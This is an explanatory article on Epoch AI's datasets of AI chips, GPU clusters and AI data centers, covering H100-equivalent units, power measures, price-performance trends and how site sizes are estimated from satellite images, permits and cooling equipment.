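# Epoch AI's datasets on AI chips, GPU clusters and AI data centers

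## What do Epoch AI's compute datasets record, and in what units?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects and publishes data on the development of artificial intelligence. It grew out of a group of volunteers who began compiling information on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers founded the organization after the success of their 2022 paper on the computing power used to train AI. Its databases now cover AI models, test results, companies and hardware. Three of the hardware datasets describe the same machinery at different scales: individual AI chips (processors specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), GPU clusters (large groups of those chips on one campus), and AI data centers (the buildings that house them).

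People who forecast or regulate AI want these counts because computing power (compute) has been a main input to AI progress. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the cluster dataset, reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues expect governments to use such data to judge their standing in AI and to plan electricity grids. Forecasters can also use a half-built site as a fair guide to compute that will run a year or more later. At the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), builders needed, or expected to need, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity.

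Epoch releases the data for free under a Creative Commons license, and donors pay for most of the work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $2.74 million in March 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for a public data center tracker. It also lists engagements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, so some of the companies that Epoch measures are also its clients, and it discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These ties are not evidence that Epoch's chip counts are biased. Epoch does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations.

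### Why the existing sources were not enough

Lists of large computers existed long before Epoch's. The best known, the Top500, ranks supercomputers by their speed on a linear algebra test in 64-bit arithmetic. That precision suits scientific simulation, but AI developers work with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Entry is also voluntary, so a cloud company can keep its largest cluster off the list to avoid publicizing it. Pilz and colleagues concluded that neither the Top500 nor MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware that also relies on submissions, had enough data to identify reliable trends.

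SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, maintains a detailed model of data centers, but the public cannot analyze it, and it focuses on present-day systems rather than history. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership acknowledges that Epoch relies heavily on industry research that analysts share publicly, and warns against treating Epoch's figures as a substitute for proprietary research.

### The datasets

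The chip database, which Epoch AI calls Machine Learning Hardware, is the oldest of the three; Pilz and colleagues cite it as a 2024 publication. It launched with over 100 chips, and as of early December 2026 Epoch puts the total at over 180. Each row describes one chip model and lists its speed in several number formats, its physical size and, where Epoch could find it, its release price. Most entries come from manufacturers' data sheets and some from news coverage or price archives, and many cells are blank. A chip qualifies if someone has used it to train a notable model, if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning, or if it is clearly designed for AI. Ordinary central processors (CPUs) do not qualify. The other datasets depend on this one because converting a count of chips into computing power requires knowing how fast each chip is.

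GPU Clusters followed in April 2025, at first under the name AI Supercomputers. Epoch renamed it because many of the systems do work unrelated to AI, or lack the networking that the most demanding AI jobs need. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) requires a system from the main study period to have reached at least 1% of the peak performance of the largest cluster known on the day the system started up. Epoch usually gives the dataset's size as "over 500" clusters, which matches the 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 in the paper by Pilz and colleagues. They also had 225 systems from earlier years.

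Each row in GPU Clusters describes a cluster as it was on a given date. When an owner raises a cluster's performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of its chips, Epoch adds a new row and links it to the old one. Adding up the rows without removing the superseded ones will count some chips twice.

Epoch AI has stopped developing this dataset, which it now labels deprecated, and directs readers to its data center database. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates the last update to March 13, 2026, though an outdated promise to add major clusters within a month of their announcement is still online. The dataset remains useful for history because its records reach back before 2019, while the data center dataset mostly leaves out sites that began operating before 2024. However, Epoch estimated that it held only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance as of March 2025.

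The successor dataset opened on November 4, 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI now calls it AI Data Centers, last updated it on November 23, 2026, and counted 99 sites in late November. Each record covers one site, defined as one or more buildings that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart, and they need not be networked together. Epoch tracks each site over time using satellite images, permits and company statements, and includes planned sites once construction has begun.

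The first 13 sites held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The share has grown more slowly lately. From mid-September to late November, the count went from 86 sites to 99, but the estimated share rose only from 44% to 46%, probably because the world's stock of chips was growing almost as fast as Epoch could add sites.

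Two more datasets cover chip sales and ownership, which nobody can see from outside a building. AI Chip Sales estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered, which gives the world total used in the coverage figures. Epoch released it on January 8, 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. AI Chip Owners, released on April 6 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), divides those chips among the large cloud companies, xAI and China. It also helps Epoch infer which chips a company has put in a particular building.

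*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) in turn bases its estimate of Amazon's Trainium chips on two Amazon data centers that Epoch had already measured. If Epoch overestimated or underestimated those two sites, its world total is likely to be off in the same direction.

### Chip performance and number formats

Manufacturers state the speed of an AI chip in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The rate depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 takes 32 bits, FP16 takes 16 and FP8 takes 8; INT8 also takes 8 bits but holds whole numbers. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed, and halving the bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. If a FLOP/s figure is given without its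 format, readers can therefore misjudge the chip's speed by a factor of two or four. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025.

Epoch AI reports peak performance, which is one chip's advertised maximum operations per second multiplied by the number of chips. This is an upper bound, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. It also doesn't account for whether a cluster's network is good enough for all its chips to work on one job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, but defends operations per second as the most useful single number available.

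Peak speed also misses some improvements, especially in inference, the running of finished models for users. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compared Epoch's chip sales data with a new index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A peak figure can therefore understate how much a chip improves on its predecessor, even though it overstates what the chip delivers at any moment.

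### H100-equivalents

A quantity like 10^20 FLOP/s is hard to picture, so Epoch usually converts it into H100-equivalents (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip) / (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is half of 3.958 × 10^15, the FP8 speed in Nvidia's specification. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed by letting the chip skip part of the work when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Epoch halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity. The numerator also needs to be the chip's ordinary ("dense") speed. Dividing a newer Nvidia chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed would double the apparent size of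 every site that uses the newer chip.

For example, Huawei produced about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its main AI chip, in 2025, according to an estimate by You and colleagues. They found no published 8-bit speed for the chip, so they assume it is roughly twice the 16-bit speed, or 1.5 to 1.6 × 10^15 operations per second, and use that figure without halving it. At the midpoint, 600,000 chips × 1.55 × 10^15 gives 9.3 × 10^20 operations per second. Dividing by 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 470,000 H100e. Their simulation, which varies the inputs within their plausible ranges, gives 460,000.

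The same arithmetic, with the specifications that Epoch uses, gives these values for single chips:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 × 10^15 | 1 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4.6 × 10^15 | about 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1.3 × 10^15 | about 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5–1.6 × 10^15 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.56–0.80 × 10^15 | 0.28–0.40 |

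The 2025 cluster paper gives performance in 16-bit FLOP/s, so converting its figures to H100-equivalents (H100e) requires a 16-bit divisor. Pilz and colleagues credit xAI's Colossus cluster with 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s from 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and the closely related H200s, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Dividing the total by Epoch's 8-bit constant, an easy mistake, would give about 100,000 H100e, half the correct figure. With the right divisor, the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the unit agree for most chips, but older chips that gain no speed from 8-bit numbers are rated half as high on the 8-bit version.

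The other mistake is to miscount the chips. Nvidia's GB200 is a package that contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 of these packages, for a total of 72 GPUs. In Epoch's experience, industry sources that report 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, but a reader who takes the phrase literally would count 100,000.

### Power

Power is the other common measure of size, and published figures often refer to different parts of a site. Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat that a single chip's cooling must be able to remove. Because nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, Epoch treats TDP as the chip's maximum sustained draw. IT power is the capacity available to all the computing equipment, including the processors, memory and network gear around the AI chips. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage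 effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power.

Epoch assumes 1.74 watts of IT power per watt of TDP for many servers. Its default PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. On those assumptions, a chip with a TDP of 1,000 watts needs about 2.1 to 2.4 kilowatts of facility capacity. Epoch's PUE, which it calls peak PUE, is a ratio of capacities. Companies normally publish an average PUE based on energy use over some period, which tends to be lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

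Confusing a site's IT power with its facility power produces errors of about 30%. When Epoch launched the data center hub in 2025, it listed sites that would soon pass one gigawatt of facility power, but its current ranking uses IT power. In late November 2026, the 99 sites had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

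The amount of compute per megawatt varies between data centers. In the same listing, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium2 chips, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100e, or roughly 790 H100e per megawatt. Oracle's site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e, or roughly 1,240 H100e per megawatt. New Carlisle is the second-largest known AI data center by power but the third-largest by compute.

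## How much more computing does a dollar buy?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch's older studies found slower growth, and its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s. These estimates cover different chips and kinds of arithmetic, which probably explains more of the gap than any recent speed-up in hardware progress.

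### GPU prices from 2006 to 2021

In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two earlier lists of GPUs. They dropped models from before 2006, partly because they could not check the older speeds against data sheets. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. They divided each model's FP32 speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or about 33% growth a year. Earlier estimates of the time needed for a tenfold improvement had ranged from 5 to 15 years.

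The data included 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, and their price-performance doubled faster, every 2.07 years. Price-performance doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years, among the 57 GPUs that offered the best FLOP/s per dollar in a given month.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu nevertheless trusted a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The machine learning group had only 26 GPUs, and its confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so those chips may have improved no faster than the rest. They also suspected that AI labs had spent more on getting top GPUs over time. The older GPUs in the group were middling value when they were new, while the newest were among the best. A lab that moves from a middling GPU to a top one gets more for its money even if no chip has improved, so the faster trend may partly reflect buyers' decisions.

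They compared the results with two well-known rules of thumb. Moore's law holds that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which they treated as a doubling of speed. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, equivalent to doubling every 1.08 years. Neither law covers price, so the fairest comparison is with raw speed, which doubled every 2.31 years in the same data. At that rate, speed grows about 90-fold over 15 years, compared with about 180-fold under Moore's law and more than 15,000-fold under Huang's law.

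### Speed, memory and energy

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos, looked at AI chips more closely. It covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and 1,948 other GPUs for comparison. The AI chips improved at these rates:

| Measure | Doubling time | 5th–95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
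| FP32 speed | 2.3 years | 2.1–2.6 |
| FP32 operations per dollar | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 |
| FP32 speed per watt | 3.0 years | 2.7–3.3 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3–6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years | 3–5 |

The price trend uses only 33 of the 47 chips. For the other GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, in line with the 2022 result.

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its main memory. At the rates in the table, ten years of progress would make a chip about 20 times faster at arithmetic but raise its bandwidth less than sixfold. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while its memory can deliver about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. It therefore has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units fully used. Engineers call this problem the memory wall.

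When a model is too large for one chip's memory, developers have to split it across several, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. Nvidia's proprietary link, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, seven times as much as the standard PCIe connection. Partly because of these bottlenecks, developers typically achieve only 20% to 70% of peak speed when training AI models, according to Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos.

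Epoch's figures for energy efficiency are harder to reconcile. The 2023 doubling time of 3.0 years implies growth of about 26% a year. Rahman's later Epoch analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports a doubling every two years, which matches the 40% in its title. However, Epoch AI's overview of AI chips pairs the 40% figure with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29%. The overview also says that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. That works out at about 32% a year, closer to 29% than to 40%.

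The difference matters for forecasts of electricity demand. The same overview describes the power draw per dollar of AI chips as roughly flat, because efficiency and price-performance have improved at similar rates. But if price-performance is now growing by 49% a year and efficiency by 29–40%, power draw per dollar will rise by roughly 6–15% a year.

### Gains from number formats

FP32 trends leave out one of the largest improvements in AI hardware. Since about 2016, chipmakers have added support for shorter number formats and tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos compared each chip's speed in the newer formats with its own FP32 speed. On average, chips were about 8 times faster using tensor cores with 16-bit numbers, about 13 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers and about 18 times faster with 4-bit whole numbers. The H100 gained more than most,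 running about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers and 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers.

Halving the number of bits explains only about a factor of two in the eightfold gain. Most of the rest comes from tensor cores and related design changes. At the FP32 rate of improvement, chipmakers would have needed about seven years to achieve the same speedup. The average is rough, though, because the dataset had tensor-core FP16 speeds for only eight chips. The study calls the estimate "very speculative".

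Chipmakers cannot get more computing from lower precision indefinitely. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, because common number formats had already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Progress can look much faster than the long-run trend when the chips being compared use different number formats. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, which is a doubling roughly every year and a half. At the doubling time of 2.5 years given in the same overview, the gain over six years would have been only about fivefold. The 17-fold figure probably includes the effect of the H100's fast 8-bit arithmetic, which the P100 lacked.

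### How to calculate operations per dollar

The 2022 study divided a chip's speed by its price. The 2023 study instead estimated the total number of operations that a buyer gets for each dollar over the chip's life:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × seconds in two years) / inflation-adjusted release price

Over two years, or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, a chip that costs $1,000 and runs at 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s would provide about 4 × 10^18 operations per dollar. This is close to the best result in the dataset, 4.2 × 10^18 for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card.

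The formula assumes that the chip runs at peak speed for two years without a break and is then worth nothing. It leaves out electricity and maintenance. Assuming a longer life would raise the figure for every purchased chip by the same proportion. The doubling time among those chips would stay the same, but a longer life would change how they compare with chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's TPUs. For the rented chips, Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos used Google Cloud's prices from July 2023 and assumed that 40% of the price was profit.

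A bigger weakness is the use of FP32. A ranking in that format would mislead a buyer who planned to use 4-bit arithmetic. The RX 7900 XTX has the best price-performance in FP32, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about ten times as many operations per dollar with 4-bit whole numbers, because it has tensor cores that support them. At the rate the study found, a tenfold improvement takes seven years.

Neither ranking shows which chip suits a large cluster. Consumer cards often look cheap per operation but lack the fast links between chips that large training runs require. The AI chips in the 2023 study had worse FP32 price-performance than other GPUs. The study suggests this is partly because buyers were also paying for memory and links, which FP32 price-performance doesn't measure.

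Release prices are also uncertain. Large buyers negotiate in private, so a cloud company may pay well below the list price. A trend based on list prices will understate the improvement if discounts have grown over time, and overstate it if they have shrunk.

At the rate Rahman (2024) estimated in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, the performance per dollar of leading data center hardware doubles about every 2.6 years. To compare such GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia DGX server by eight. The result includes a share of the cost of the server and its internal links, which a buyer has to pay for anyway.

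### The chips that companies actually bought

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, the source of the 49% figure, replaces the list of chip models with estimates of actual purchases. It covers 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance per chip × chips sold) / sum of (price per chip × chips sold)

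Epoch's analysis weights each chip by its share of spending, whereas in the older studies a GPU that hardly anyone bought counted as much as a bestseller. Epoch mostly uses estimates of what customers paid instead of list prices. For the H100, for example, it assumes $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It uses a single price for most other chips, so the analysis misses later discounts on them.

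Epoch also changed the measure of performance to bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long gets the same score in both formats, so shortening the numbers does not by itself count as progress. The measure does include gains from tensor cores. The H100's FP32 speed is about a fifteenth of its tensor-core FP16 speed, so even after adjusting for the number of bits, the chip would score about 7.5 times lower in FP32.

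Measured this way, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

The growth behind that average was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to about 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because price-performance grew slowly at first and then steeply. Twelve quarters with only one such changeover are weak evidence of how fast price-performance will grow over the next few years.

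| Published | Chips | Measure per dollar | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 470 GPUs, equal weight | FP32 speed | 2.46 years |
| 2023 | 33 AI chips, equal weight | FP32 operations over two years | 2.1 years |
| 2024 | Leading data center hardware | Peak speed, probably with server costs | about 2.6 years |
| 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 years |

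Switching to bit-operations probably accounts for much of the faster rate. Epoch AI also compares the P100 with Nvidia's GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much in real terms but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. From 2016 to 2025, that is also about 49% a year, so on this measure the pace since 2023 looks no faster than before. However, the comparison covers only one pair of chips, and it includes the one-time gain from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

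Weighting by spending lowers the average computing per dollar, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are high. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times the average for late 2025, but it made up less than 3% of spending in that quarter. Part of its advantage exists because Epoch prices Nvidia chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but prices TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, since Google has mostly kept them for its own data centers. An outside buyer would probably have to pay more for TPUs.

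Weighting also brings back the problem that worried Hobbhahn and Besiroglu in 2022, because a change in what people buy can look like a change in technology. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by about 9%. Sales had almost stopped by the third quarter, which raised the measured growth rate even though no chip had improved. Such shifts belong in a forecast of how much compute a budget will buy, but they distort a measure of how fast chip engineering is advancing.

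All these estimates use peak speeds from specification sheets, and actual gains can differ considerably. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two Blackwell servers running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Based on the specifications, the newer server should have delivered at most 1.25 times as much performance per dollar. In the most favorable test it delivered 2.31 times as much, mainly because its larger memory let the engineers spread the model across the chips in a way the older server could not support.

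## How does Epoch estimate the size of a cluster or data center?

Epoch built its cluster dataset mostly from what owners had published about their systems, and its data center dataset mostly from physical evidence such as cooling equipment. For a cluster, Epoch usually calculates power from the number of chips. For a data center, it usually has to estimate the power first, then work out how many chips that power could run.

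### Clusters: from chip counts to power and cost

To find clusters, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", repeating them for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracted the names and chip counts of the systems on those pages. After removing duplicates, the team had about 2,500 candidates. They then checked candidates by hand and added systems from the Top500, Epoch's database of AI models and a GPU rental site. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

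The dataset grew to 825 entries, but the published analysis uses only 470. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside their definition, most because they had less than 1% of the leading cluster's performance. They also left out 92 possible duplicates, 36 systems that might span several sites, 15 with weak evidence and 113 that were still planned. For clusters that started up after 2024, Epoch AI uses a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100e instead of the 1% threshold.

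To protect its sources, Epoch hides the names of Chinese clusters in its public data and rounds their figures to one significant digit, which can shift a value by up to a third. According to Pilz and colleagues, some Chinese web pages lost their content or began to carry malware after public reports cited them.

Few owners publish their power needs, so for 85% of the systems the team calculated peak power from the chips:

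power = chip TDP × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

TDP stands in for the chip's own power draw. The system overhead covers processors, storage and network equipment, and PUE adds cooling and other building loads. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts each. The paper uses an overhead of 2.03, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia server, and a PUE of 1.10 for 2025:

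200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

Epoch has since lowered the overhead to 1.82, which would bring the estimate for Colossus down to about 280 MW. Both estimates are close to the 300 MW that the local utility expected to be supplying to the site by autumn 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Pilz and colleagues also compared their calculations with the power figures that some owners had reported, and found a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 20% too large, and because some owners count only the computing equipment while others count the whole facility.

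Hardware cost follows a similar formula when the owner has not published it:

cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of each server, 1.23 covers the network between servers, and 0.85 is a bulk discount. Multiplied together, they put the cost of a cluster at about 1.7 times the list price of its chips. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips listed at $30,000 each would cost about $510 million, excluding the building, electricity and maintenance.

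The team puts the 90% confidence interval at about a factor of three in either direction, so the cluster in the example could have cost from $170 million to $1.5 billion. Discounts are one reason the range is so wide. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reportedly got close to 50% off the GPUs in its Summit supercomputer, well above the 15% used in the formula for every buyer.

Because the dataset relies on public information, it misses owners who have no reason to publicize their clusters. Overall coverage was 10–20%, but Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 20–37% of all H100s and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia benefits from publicizing its customers' projects, whereas Google at the time kept its TPUs in its own buildings and published little about them. Coverage also varied by company, from about 43% of Meta's H100s to none of Apple's. A company with a low total in this dataset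 may therefore just have published little about its chips.

### Finding a data center and following its construction

A building that has to get rid of hundreds of megawatts of heat is hard to hide, even if its owner doesn't publish a chip count. Epoch first learns of most data centers from news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases, then looks for the exact location in permits or satellite images. For instance, after *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

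Epoch AI uses three features to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, which are smaller rectangular units in rows along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States is usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building.

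Epoch uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite to spot cleared land and new buildings. These images have a resolution of only ten meters, but the satellite takes them often. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch needs images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, and it often buys these from commercial vendors. It sometimes also uses video and thermal images from drones to work out whether a site is running.

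A series of images can reveal delays that a company has not announced. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations.

Images are less useful for telling when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated on November 1, 2026, gives the reasoning for each of the eight buildings at the Texas site. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, but few cars were parked beside them. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, reported only 200 MW in operation, about enough for two buildings. Epoch therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, Oracle announced that it had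 delivered six buildings.

For Buildings 7 and 8, Epoch had no such announcement. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch assumed it would also need about seven more months, which gave a start date of November 1. But the same timeline lists Building 3 as starting in late May, about eight months after the September image. An eight-month gap would move Building 8's start to late November. A quarter of Abilene's listed 824 MW of IT power depends on this comparison.

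### What permits add

Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity can serve as an estimate of the site's power capacity. But Epoch has found that some sites, especially the largest, have much less backup than that, and it checks the generator total against other evidence.

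Applications for gas turbines can be more informative, with blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Permits are also among Epoch's best sources on buildings that do not exist yet, although what gets built can differ from the plans. At Colossus, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI's permits covered only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Many places outside the United States publish no permits online, so Epoch has less information there.

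### From cooling equipment to power

Since computers turn their electricity into heat, the size of a site's cooling system is a guide to their power. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

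The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives the facility power.

Epoch tested the first part of this method at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those dimensions, the model predicted a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

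144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. However, the test covers only cooling capacity, and predicting that accurately does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the computers' power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, well under half the cooling capacity of the building in the test. Cooling overhead could not account for a gap that large. Google may have installed spare cooling, or Epoch may have given more weight to other evidence.

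### From power to chips and cost

Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the cluster paper, argued in late 2024 that this limits how useful such images are for tracking compute. Epoch infers the chip type from its estimates of which chips each company owns, assuming that chips start operating about one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two TPU generations.

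Dividing the site's IT power by the power needed per chip then gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

A building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, assuming the combined overhead of 1.74 that Epoch uses for many servers. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, the building would have about 115,000 H100e. When Epoch knows the number of chips, it reverses the calculation to estimate the power, and it trusts that result more than one from the cooling model.

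Epoch's assumption about which chips a building uses can affect its compute figure more than the power estimate does. In Epoch's data, all the buildings at Google's Omaha site have the same 79 MW of IT power. But Epoch assumes that newer buildings use newer TPUs, so it estimates 40,000 H100e for the first building, which opened in 2024, 111,000 for the third, from mid-2026, and about 400,000 for a fifth, projected for 2028. If Google put older chips in a new building, Epoch's compute figure could be far too high even with an accurate power estimate.

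This use of ownership data could make Epoch's reasoning circular. Its figures for xAI's chips come from its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centers. If Epoch used those figures to estimate which chips are in the same data centers, it would only be repeating its earlier assumptions. It therefore uses only the parts of the ownership dataset that do not depend on its data center estimates.

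Epoch estimates a data center's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utilities. At that rate, Abilene's 824 MW come to about $31 billion. Epoch uses the same rate for every site, whatever its chips or opening date, so the cost estimates add no information beyond the power estimates. They can't be used, for instance, to tell whether Google builds more cheaply than Microsoft.

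When Epoch AI launched the dataset in 2025, it gave a rate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The current rate is lower mainly because it is per gigawatt of IT power, so the drop does not mean data centers have become cheaper. Epoch assumes 1.14 watts of IT power for each watt of server power, and dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, nearly the same as the current rate.

### How accurate are the estimates?

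Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of about 71 to 140 MW. The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, and a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn. But where Epoch had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so errors at new sites are probably larger.

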